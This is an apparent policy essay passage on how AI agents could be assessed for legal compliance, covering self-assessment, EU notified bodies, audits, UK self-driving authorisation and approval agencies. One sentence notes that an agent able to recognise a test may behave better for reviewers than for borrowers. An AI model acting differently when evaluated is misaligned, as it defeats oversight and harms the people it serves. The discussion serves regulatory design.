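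A provider knows its agent better than anyone else does because it has the training data, the logs and the earlier versions, and knows which failures led to each change. An outside assessor starts with a file the provider wrote and has to work out from it which questions to ask. Providers can also assess an agent while it is still easy to change. Autischer and colleagues found that their questionnaire was more useful as a guide during development than as a final check, and that much of the documentation came about as a by-product.

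Fast assessment matters more for AI agents than for toys. A provider that replaces an agent's underlying model can rerun its own tests overnight. If an outside assessor had to approve every new version, the provider might keep using an older model that breaks the law more often while it waited.

The cost of self-assessment depends on the duty. Software can check the contact-point rule almost for free, but assessing harassment costs far more. If three reviewers each read 600 contact histories for ten minutes apiece, they need 300 hours. An outside assessor would need the same 300 hours and would also charge for learning how the agent works. Self-assessment therefore saves money mainly on preparation, and less on the reading that an open standard like harassment requires.

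### Why it is a poor judge of its own legality

Every provider that assesses itself has a conflict of interest, because a failed assessment delays sales. With most products, the customer's interests make this conflict less harmful. Carmakers have commercial reasons to build working brakes, since the people who buy the cars would be the first to suffer from bad ones. Customers' interests give much weaker protection against AI agents that break the law. A lender may well prefer a debt-collection agent that puts unlawful pressure on borrowers, because it collects more money. The borrowers suffer the harm, but they chose neither the agent nor the provider.

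Unclear law makes the conflict worse, because a provider can favour itself without lying. Suppose five of the 600 histories are borderline cases of harassment, all three reviewers give their honest opinions, and the agent fails if two of them object to the same history. If each reviewer objects to a borderline history half the time (treating their judgements as independent), the agent has about a 3% chance of passing. If the provider picks more tolerant reviewers, who object one time in five, the same agent has a 58% chance.

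Even when violations of a rule can be counted, a provider that controls the records can choose which results to report. Suppose its agent omits the contact point at twice the permitted rate and so has a 15% chance of passing the more lenient test. If the provider runs that test five times and files only the best result, its chance of filing a pass rises to 56%.

The provider also employs the people who might object, so it can dismiss them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak wrote that the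 company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The public evidence does not settle who is right. When a company assesses itself, outsiders will find it hard to tell the justified dismissal of an assessor from retaliation.

A mandate can reduce these problems while keeping self-assessment. It could require the provider to keep every test result, let the regulator choose the reviewers, and protect staff who report a breach. These measures would not remove the provider's interest in the outcome, but they would make it easier to spot when the provider has read the law in its own favour.

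### A checklist for the debt-collection provider

The following checklist adapts Annex VI to the sample requirement for debt-collection agents. There are no real contact histories before release, so the provider has to use simulated borrowers, or a small supervised pilot if the mandate allows one. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, gives trading firms a self-assessment template that goes through their regulation article by article, and a regulator could provide a similar template for debt-collection agents.

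| Subject | What the provider does | What it keeps in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Gives someone outside sales and development the power to block a release | That person's name and every objection they raised |
| Legal duties | Lists each duty and writes down how it reads the unclear ones, with the best argument against its reading | The dated list and the name of the responsible lawyer |
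| Test plan | Sets sample sizes and pass marks before testing, and includes the harshest instructions a lender may give | The plan and any later changes to it |
| Contact point | Runs 30,000 simulated contacts in every language and channel, and calls some of the numbers to see if anyone answers | Every run, including the failed ones |
| Harassment, coercion and undue influence | Has three reviewers from outside the company read 600 full histories | Each reviewer's findings, and who selected and paid the reviewers |
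| Doubtful cases | Runs scripted conversations in which the agent should hand over to a human | Transcripts of the conversations in which it did not |
| Monitoring | Makes the agent stop after a set number of messages without a contact point, and reviews real histories every month | Alerts, complaints and what the provider did about them |
| Declaration | Confirms that the agent on sale is the version it tested, then signs | The model version and the signed declaration |

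The provider would repeat the whole self-assessment every year, as trading firms do, and rerun the relevant tests whenever it changed the model or the instructions that lenders may give.

### Signs of a hollow self-assessment

A lender's lawyer or a market surveillance official who reads the finished file should look for these warning signs:

- The file contains only successful tests. Agents fail often during development, so a clean record usually means that someone left the failures out.
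- The provider set the pass mark after it had seen the results.
- Every unclear legal question has an answer that favours the company, and nobody has written down the opposing argument.
- The simulated borrowers are calm and polite, and the test instructions are milder than those lenders actually use.
- The provider excuses poor results for one group by saying that the product is not meant for them. An art installation may perhaps treat old people as a secondary audience, but a debt-collection agent will call them anyway.
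- The tests cover an earlier model than the one on sale.
- Nobody can name anything that the assessment changed. Autischer and colleagues had to rebuild most of their system before they were willing to pass it.

An official with only an hour should probably ask for the failed tests first. A provider that has tested its agent with angry, frightened and confused borrowers will have many failures, and can explain what it did about each one.

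## Review by a notified body

A notified body reads the provider's file before the system goes on sale and can refuse a certificate, whereas under self-assessment the file may go unread until somebody complains. The AI Act requires this outside review for only a few kinds of system, mainly biometric ones and regulated products such as medical devices, so the debt-collection agent would not need it. A legality mandate could extend the requirement to such agents. How well that would protect borrowers depends partly on who chooses and pays the reviewer, and on what the reviewer does when the law sets no definite standard to check against.

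### From application to certificate

Suppose a company sells an agent that spots banned supporters at a football ground by their faces. If there is no harmonised standard or common specification to apply, the company must go to a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the procedure:

1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice. It submits the technical documentation, a description of its quality management system and a written declaration that it has not lodged the same application with another body.
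2. The notified body audits the quality management system against Article 17 and sends the provider a reasoned decision.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, the provider must give it full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
4. It may ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
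5. It may demand access to the trained model, including the parameters, but only with a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means of checking have failed.
6. It issues a certificate, possibly with conditions, or refuses with detailed reasons. If the training data caused the refusal, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.
7. It audits the quality management system periodically, with access to the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems. During these audits it may test certified systems again.

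The notified body's power to run its own tests is the biggest advance on self-assessment, but the body is required to use it only when it finds the provider's tests inadequate. A provider with a well-written file could therefore get a certificate without anyone outside the company having operated the agent. This is a serious weakness for a legality mandate, because the provider chose the wording of its own tests, and mildly worded tests can miss breaches. A drafter should make some outside testing compulsory.

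In practice, a notified body may get little access to the model, because many agents run on a model that another company supplies and the provider has no parameters to hand over. The European Union's July 2026 amendments require the provider and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the technical access that the provider needs to comply. A careful provider would use that agreement to secure access for the notified body too.

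Much of Annex VII also applies to regulated products. For example, the notified body that reviews an insulin pump under medical device law has the same powers to see data, demand tests and, as a last resort, inspect the model itself.

### How long a certificate lasts

Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four years for a use listed in Annex III and five years for a regulated product. The provider can renew it only after a reassessment. If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. Providers must be able to appeal the body's decision.

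At 200,000 contacts a month, the debt-collection agent would make 9.6 million contacts under one four-year certificate. The agent will probably change long before the certificate expires, so the four-year limit matters less than that figure suggests. The provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A provider that replaced its underlying model every four months would have to notify the body eleven times in four years.

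If each model replacement required rereading 600 contact histories, with three reviewers per history, the reading alone would take 3,300 hours. The notified body will be under pressure to treat most changes as supplements. A mandate could specify which tests to repeat for a new model, such as the whole contact-point test and a smaller sample of histories.

### Who can become a notified body

Each member state appoints a notifying authority, which examines applicants and reports the successful ones to the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant holds an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relied on other evidence. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, Germany planned to use the structures it already has for bodies that review medical devices, machinery and radio equipment.

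Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and bars it from selling consultancy that could compromise its judgement. The body must also have liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability, and permanent access to enough technical, scientific and legal staff. Lawyers mostly have a supporting role under the Act, but they would do much of the assessment under a legality mandate, so a testing laboratory with few lawyers would be poorly equipped for it.

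No member state appears to have designated a notified body under the AI Act by late 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks national implementation, found that only nine of the 27 member states had appointed both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by 17 June. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation can start only after the EU and the member states have adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. Its members have an interest in quick designation because they would like the work, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, also reports that the Commission's consultations identified delays in designating assessment bodies as a critical bottleneck.

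As a stopgap, a body already notified under a product law may assess the AI in products covered by that law if the earlier procedure checked its independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and can use a single application for both laws where the product law provides for one. Biometric systems have no such stopgap. If no body has been designated for them by 2 December 2027, a provider that has no standard to apply will be unable to get the review it needs unless a public authority acts as the notified body.

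A legality mandate would start with less expertise to draw on, because no established profession tests whether machines obey the law. People with the necessary skills work in law firms, audit firms and software laboratories, and few of them have worked together. The legislature should probably count the available reviewers before it sets a start date.

### What platform auditors do with vague duties

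Outside reviewers already give opinions on whether companies comply with broad legal duties. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Some of the duties audited are fairly concrete, such as letting users declare that a post is advertising. Others are as open to interpretation as a ban on harassment, such as the duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to elections and fundamental rights.

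The first 19 reports came out at the end of 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts negative results for 18 of the 19 services. Failing a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so a service could meet most of its obligations and still get a negative result. The results still show that auditors paid by the platforms were willing to find fault. In the second round, which covered 23 services, content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions, according to KPMG, which carries out some of these audits.

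In the first round of audits, KPMG found two reports with an overall disclaimer, meaning that the auditor gave no opinion at all, and many more disclaimers on single obligations. KPMG links the disclaimers to the formal investigations that the Commission had opened into seven services. Auditors could still examine a platform's systems during an investigation, but they probably held back because the Commission had yet to settle what the duty required. That left them without a benchmark and at risk of contradicting the regulator.

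Some audit reports disclose that the platform itself had defined what would count as compliance, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Even a thorough audit against the platform's own definition may not establish whether the platform obeys the law.

The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms assessed a simple duty, which was to let users label advertising. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors apparently interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency practices, which one might expect to be among the easier things to check.

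The case of X shows that a critical auditor risks losing its client. FTI Consulting audited the platform in the first round and gave relatively harsh opinions, including on obligations that the Commission was investigating. For the next round X hired another firm, BDO, as the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes. Other auditors will have noticed the switch, though it does not prove that X wanted a milder opinion, since companies change auditors for many reasons. The law forbids fees that depend on the result and makes platforms change auditors after ten years, but it allows a platform to replace an auditor after a harsh opinion.

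A notified body would face stronger pressure than these auditors do. A platform that receives a negative audit opinion stays online and has to explain what it will do about the recommendations. A provider that fails a notified body's review cannot sell its product, so it has far more reason to look for a lenient reviewer.

### GDPR certification: the authority approves the criteria first

Under Article 42 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company can choose to have a particular processing operation certified, such as the way a cloud service stores its customers' payroll records. Many of the GDPR's duties are open-ended, including the duty to take "appropriate" security measures, so the certifier needs something more definite to check.

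The designer of the certification scheme writes detailed criteria, and a data protection authority must approve them as a fair statement of what the law requires before anyone issues a certificate. For a Europe-wide seal, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, must approve them. The certifier then applies the approved criteria and must give the authority its reasons for granting or withdrawing a certificate. The authority can also order a withdrawal. A certificate lasts at most three years and does not reduce the company's responsibility.

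This deals with much of the benchmark problem that platform auditors ran into, but it is slow. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, but the Board did not approve the first Europe-wide seal, Europrivacy, until October 2022. Approved criteria can also end up focusing on paperwork, because checking that a company carried out a risk assessment is easier than judging whether it drew the right conclusion. For the debt-collection agent, a criterion such as "the provider has a policy against harassment" would be very easy to certify but of almost no use to borrowers.

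### The breast implants that passed eight visits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality management system. In 2010 the French authorities discovered that PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

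The German courts asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body. In February 2017 (C-219/15), the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court left the conditions for patients' damages claims to national law. The German courts rejected Schmitt's claim.

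The ruling leaves a gap, since a body that never looks at the product is unlikely to find evidence against it. The EU closed part of the gap in its 2017 medical device regulation, which requires at least one unannounced audit every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits, but it does not require any of them to be unannounced, or require the reviewer to test the system as customers receive it.

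An AI provider could easily copy PIP's fraud by submitting an agent with cautious instructions for review and selling lenders the same agent with harsher ones. This would also be easier to catch than the implant fraud was. The notified body could draw a random sample of real conversations from the lenders' logs without warning and check that the instructions and model version match those in the certified file. The logs have to come from the lenders, or from a system the provider cannot edit, because PIP controlled the records it showed its auditors.

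### The Gujarat experiment

PIP deceived its reviewer, but in the Indian state of Gujarat the reviewers themselves were at fault. Large polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules. The other plants went on choosing and paying their auditors as before. For the 233 plants, four things changed:

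- The experiment assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so no plant paid its own auditor.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements shortly afterwards, and the auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Suspiciously many reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Replacing bad auditors with good ones does not fully explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones.

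Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Honest reports mattered because the regulator was prepared to punish serious violations. A mandate that improved its reviewers would probably achieve much less if the regulator were inactive.

The experiment has two limits as a guide to assessing AI agents. It changed several things together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the pay for accuracy. The researchers could also tell when an auditor was wrong, because a chimney has a definite concentration of dust when it is measured. Compliance with the contact-point rule is a similarly definite fact, but compliance with the ban on harassment is not.

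### Which faults a better design can cure

The easiest fault to remove is the provider's choice of reviewer. The regulator can assign notified bodies at random and set the fee. The EU already does part of this for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission assigns those reviews and can withdraw the task from a notified body that does it badly. The provider still pays, but this is probably a minor problem when the fee is fixed and the provider cannot switch to another notified body. The Gujarat results cannot confirm this.

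Random assignment would also make lenient reviewers visible. Suppose two notified bodies each review 40 debt-collection agents, and one fails twelve while the other fails three. If providers chose their own reviewers, the second body could say that it attracts better agents. Under random assignment that explanation is weak, since chance alone would produce so large a gap only about once in fifty times. The gap would not show which body was right, but the regulator could then look at how each one reads the law. This comparison works even for harassment, where nobody can prove that a single verdict was wrong.

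Repeat checks catch careless or dishonest work on rules whose violations can be counted. If a notified body has overlooked missing contact points in 30 of 600 histories, a second reviewer who rereads 60 of the 600 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30. Rereading 60 histories takes little enough work to do in every review.

The missing benchmark needs a different remedy, which is to let reviewers send the regulator a question of law and get an answer within a few weeks. The regulator should publish the answer so that every reviewer applies it. Otherwise a notified body that finds a duty unclear will probably do what the platform auditors did, and either borrow the client's definition or decline to reach a conclusion. The GDPR model goes further by requiring approval of all the criteria in advance, but this suits a stable body of law better than a new one.

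These measures would still miss some faults. An agent that can recognise a test may behave better with an honest reviewer than with a borrower, and changing how the reviewer is chosen doesn't prevent this. Sampling real conversations helps, but only after release. Random assignment also requires several competent bodies to choose from, and at the end of 2026 there are apparently none under the AI Act.

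### Auditors under the White House accord

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors, under much looser rules, and to form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September.

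The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their own auditors a month before they know exactly what standards apply. Hiring auditors early could still be useful if they spend that month learning how the company works. But if they begin by assessing the company against criteria it proposes, they will repeat the weakness of the first platform audits.

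The standards concern internal controls, so this work will probably be more like auditing a quality management system than testing a particular agent. Neither the deadline nor the accord creates a certificate that an agent obeys the law.

### Reviewing the debt-collection agent

Suppose the legislature requires the debt-collection agent to undergo assessment under Annex VII of the AI Act, but replaces the Act's requirements with the sample requirement set out earlier. The regulator assigns the notified body. At almost every step, the reviewer has to interpret the law as well as determine what the agent does.

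| Step | What the reviewer does | Question of law |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Checks which country, channels and lender instructions the file covers | Is a reminder sent the day before a payment is due a contact "about overdue loans"? |
| Quality management system | Asks who monitors changes in the law and who can block a release | Is the provider's list of legal duties complete? |
| Technical documentation | Reads all the test results, starting with the failures | Has the provider read the unclear duties correctly? |
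| Contact-point test | Repeats part of the 30,000-contact test and calls some of the numbers | Can a borrower "get information" from a line with a 40-minute queue? |
| Contact histories | Has three of its own reviewers read 600 histories | What counts as harassment, coercion or undue influence? |
| Doubtful cases | Runs conversations that the provider has not seen | Was the case unclear enough that the agent should have stopped? |
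| Surveillance | Draws real histories from lenders without notice | Does a new court ruling change the earlier verdict? |

The questions about contact points are manageable because a reviewer can describe the queue and the regulator can decide how long a wait is acceptable. That decision will then apply to every agent on the market.

The histories are harder to assess. In one hypothetical case, a borrower tells the agent that she has lost her job. The agent replies politely that many people in her position ask their family for help. Over the next three weeks it repeats the suggestion five times, at reasonable hours and without threats or false statements. One reviewer considers this undue influence on someone in distress. Another considers it an ordinary suggestion made rather too often. The third is unsure, and no court has ruled on anything similar.

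Under the sample requirement, an agent fails if there are two findings of a breach in the same history, so the unsure reviewer's vote decides whether the product can go on sale. If the reviewer's employer depended on the provider for its next contract, the reviewer would tend to resolve the doubt in the provider's favour. Assigning the notified body at random removes that pressure, but the reviewer still has no rule to apply.

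The notified body should send the question to the regulator rather than settle it by a one-vote majority. Annex VII lets a certificate carry conditions, so if the rest of the review went well, a mandate could let the body certify the agent on condition that, until the regulator answers, it does not suggest that borrowers ask relatives for money. The provider could then sell the agent while borrowers were protected from that suggestion.

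The reasons for such decisions should also be public. Annex VII requires the notified body to explain its decision to the provider but gives borrowers no right to see the explanation. If several notified bodies each decided privately how often an agent may suggest asking relatives for money, they would gradually create a private version of debt-collection law. A borrower can challenge a rule in court only if she knows it exists, so a mandate should require the bodies to publish how they interpreted each duty, with the provider's trade secrets removed.

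## Approval by a government authority before deployment

Under government pre-approval, the regulator assesses the agent itself. If a notified body cannot tell whether a debt-collection agent has unduly influenced a borrower, it has to ask the regulator and wait, whereas a regulator doing the assessment can decide the question directly. The regulator also does not depend on the provider for its next contract, and a court can usually review its decision. Britain has perhaps the most detailed law of this kind for machines. Before a car can legally count as self-driving there, a minister must accept that it can drive both safely and legally.

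### How a car gets authorisation in Britain

A self-driving car needs two approvals. Type approval is the ordinary check that a model meets technical rules, such as those on brakes and emissions. The second approval is authorisation, in which the Secretary of State for Transport then decides under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* whether the model may drive itself. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) gives the practical work on both approvals to the Vehicle Certification Agency, which already approves ordinary cars.

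The Act leaves it to later regulations to set the form of the application, the fee and who may apply. It also does not specify what evidence an applicant must submit. The company will probably need a safety case, a structured argument that supports each claim about the car with evidence. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's consultation on the draft safety principles, a planned UN regulation would require a safety case for type approval. Officials would also evaluate the company's methods for simulation, track tests and road tests.

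The authority can also run its own tests, since the regulations may provide for the examination of vehicles. The Vehicle Certification Agency and the agency that runs Britain's driving tests have adapted the examiners' assessment framework to self-driving cars, and intend to use it first for pilot schemes. A driving examiner watches someone drive through a real junction and decides whether they handled it properly, which is closer to judging lawful conduct than anything in the EU AI Act's procedures.

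The authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself, for example on motorways but not in city centres. It must also specify how the self-driving feature switches on and off, and whether someone must be ready to take over. The minister can attach further conditions. An authorisation can cover one car or a whole model. It takes effect when it appears in a public register.

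If nobody in a driverless taxi is responsible for the vehicle, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. The taxi company may need a permit to carry passengers too, and in London the government can grant one only if Transport for London consents.

### The company that answers for the car

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or individual with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. The entity must be of good repute, competent and financially sound. The Department for Transport interprets "financially sound" as having enough money to update the software throughout the car's life and to pay any penalties. An AI agent needs a responsible company for the same reasons. If the provider of a debt-collection agent went bankrupt, lenders could keep using the agent with nobody to update it when the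 law changed.

Authorisation relies heavily on what the company tells the government, so giving false information relevant to safety, or withholding it, is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of an incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. The company may have to nominate a manager to answer for the information. If the company commits the basic offence, that manager is also guilty of it unless they took all reasonable precautions.

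An applicant that concealed how often its cars stop unlawfully in bus lanes would commit neither of these offences if the information had no bearing on safety, although the general law of fraud might still apply. A drafter who borrows the offences for a legality mandate should therefore extend them to any information relevant to legal compliance.

### Suspension after a single infraction

The minister can suspend, change or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement if the company has failed to meet a requirement, if the car no longer passes the self-driving test in every place it has permission to drive, or if the car has committed even one traffic infraction. The minister can also suspend the authorisation on suspicion while investigating. The company has rights of appeal.

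The minister also has milder options. After an infraction, the minister can order the company to take steps that make similar ones less likely, or to compensate other road users for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance.

The Act allows the minister to suspend an authorisation over one infraction but does not require it. The self-driving test itself tolerates a low risk of infractions. At the tolerated rate of one missing contact point in 10,000 contacts, the debt-collection agent would commit about 20 breaches a month, so an authority with the same power could suspend it at almost any time. Providers and borrowers could not predict when it would do so. A mandate should require the authority to publish the threshold at which it normally acts.

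### The draft safety principles

The minister may not authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The UK government published a draft in June 2026 with ten principles. They say that self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
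5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory in which they operate

The first principle makes legality part of the safety assessment. It goes beyond the Act's own definition of driving "legally", because much of the Highway Code is advice that a driver can ignore without committing an offence. However, the principle does not indicate how many lapses are acceptable.

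The Act allows the government to require self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, or safer. The government chose the same level. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that going beyond the planned UN regulation would delay self-driving cars and the safety benefits it expects from them. Members of the public in its research workshops moderately supported the choice, and supported it more once they understood that a careful and competent driver is better than an average one.

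The draft describes this standard in terms of behaviour because examiners can observe behaviour before a car goes on sale. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. Its benchmark is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

### Why the government declined to set a number

Some people who responded to the government's earlier research wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government declined for three main reasons. Small trials produce too little data for statistically significant conclusions. A fair benchmark is hard to set, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures also arrive too late, since the minister must decide before the cars are in widespread use.

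The first reason is very strong for serious accidents. About 1,600 people die on British roads each year in roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, or about one death per 200 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. The Waymo research that the government cites covered 56.7 million miles.

This argument is much weaker against a numerical standard for legality, because infractions are far more common than deaths. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 30,000 miles in a month. If they commit no infractions, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one per 10,000 miles. Comparing that rate with human drivers' would still be difficult, because most human infractions go unrecorded.

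For debt collection, the contact-point rule can have a number for the same reason. Harassment is more like road deaths because it is rarer, and it also takes far more work to detect. There seems to be no reliable figure for how often human collectors harass people.

### Since the consultation closed

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The government appears not to have published a final statement of principles by early December 2026, so it cannot yet have authorised a vehicle under the Act. The law firm CMS expects full implementation of the Act, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027.

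In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology association ITS UK backed the draft as a sensible foundation. The Institute of the Motor Industry was more critical, objecting that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate driverless vehicles (Salisbury, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, 2026). That objection would also apply to AI agents, because a lender's employee who rewrites an approved agent's instructions can make it break the law, just as a mechanic who misaligns a sensor can make an approved car unsafe. MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, and the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that the authorities will continue to monitor them on the road.

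In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee doubts that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's complex roads. The committee wants Transport for London to take over the power to grant passenger permits from the government. A legality mandate would raise a similar question about evidence, since an agent that follows the law in one country may not do so in another.

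The passenger permits have been available since 15 May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). But London's first robotaxi service, which uses Wayve's technology and Uber's app, did not use this route. Its cars have private hire licences, so the law still requires a human driver (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). Britain's procedure is therefore detailed but has no record of results so far.

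### China's tests before launch

China already requires generative AI to be tested for unlawful content before the public can use it. Since August 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. The provider runs the tests or hires someone to run them, and officials review the results. This is formally a filing, but in practice it works much like an approval.

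*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists 31 risks. They range from subversion and discrimination to copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets and misuse of personal information. The document sets these minimums:

| What the test checks | Question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
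|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The provider checks the answers in the first row with human reviewers, keyword searches and a classification model. The 90% threshold applies to each method. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

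The third test would be useful in a legality mandate because a similar cap on unnecessary handovers would fail an agent that avoided breaches by passing every case to a human.

The pass marks are less useful as a template. A 90% mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, although the rate in ordinary use may be lower because the test questions deliberately cover risky subjects. The tests also examine a model's answers rather than its actions, so an agent could answer every question about trade secrets correctly and still copy a competitor's confidential files.

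### Proposals for an approval agency for AI

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them in the United States. He argued that courts would struggle with algorithms whose workings and harms are hard to trace, and that a federal agency could build the necessary expertise. The agency would classify algorithms, set standards and require disclosure, but would require approval before sale only for the most dangerous algorithms.

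In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum programme of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They find that it fits the most advanced AI models badly in several ways. The product is hard to define because developers keep changing a model and others build on it. Nobody knows enough about the possible harms to say which experiments would rule them out. Risks can spread from one system to others, and many companies share the work of building and running a system. They don't reject approval altogether, but think regulators should first learn from lighter rules and better tests.

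Some of these problems are smaller for a legality mandate. A drug trial has to discover what harm a medicine does, but the law already defines many of the harms an agent must avoid, at least where it uses bright-line rules. The product is still hard to define. Unlike a pill, whose formula stays the same after approval, a debt-collection agent depends on a model, a set of instructions and a lender's systems, any of which may change soon afterwards.

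O'Keefe and colleagues propose a minimum evaluation score for high-stakes settings. The law should set a separate minimum for each duty, or at least for each duty whose breach would seriously hurt someone. If there were only one overall score, an agent could fail all 20 harassment scenarios in a set of 1,000 and still score 98% by passing everything else.

### Delay, capture and scarce expertise

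The most obvious objection to government approval is delay. If the authority takes six months to assess an agent and the provider replaces the underlying model every four months, each approval arrives after the next version is ready. Delay can also harm borrowers, who meanwhile deal with older agents or human collectors.

Approving some changes in advance is part of the remedy. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan for future changes with the original application and then make those changes without asking again. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles summary of responses and next steps* reports that respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted the safety principles to cover software updates and re-authorisation after major changes. The government prefers to deal with updates through other parts of the scheme, such as conditions on each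 authorisation. It still has to decide which updates need a new authorisation.

A deadline for the authority would also help, as long as a missed deadline does not count as approval. Refunding the applicant's fee when the authority misses the deadline would put pressure on officials without allowing an untested agent to be deployed.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to prevent. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the 737 MAX's certification on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that the agency had delegated too much of the certification work and supervised it too weakly. The agency had approved the aircraft without properly understanding the flight control software that contributed to both crashes.

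The British scheme has a built-in conflict of this kind. The Department for Transport promotes a self-driving industry that could be worth up to £42 billion by 2035, and it also approves the cars. The Act provides some protection by making the register public, requiring the minister to publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform, and having separate inspectors investigate accidents. A legality mandate could go further by making approval the job of an authority with no responsibility for promoting the industry. It should also require that authority to publish its reasons for each approval.

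The 737 MAX also illustrates the shortage of experts, since a regulator that cannot do the technical work tends to leave it to the company. An authority for AI agents would compete for staff with companies that pay far more. But an authority that approves debt-collection agents can use officials who already investigate complaints about human collectors, just as Britain can use driving examiners. These officials know what harassment looks like, and technical staff or outside laboratories can run the tests that software can score. An authority responsible for every kind of agent and every law would have no such group of officials.

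### Liberty, and a state that approves its own agents

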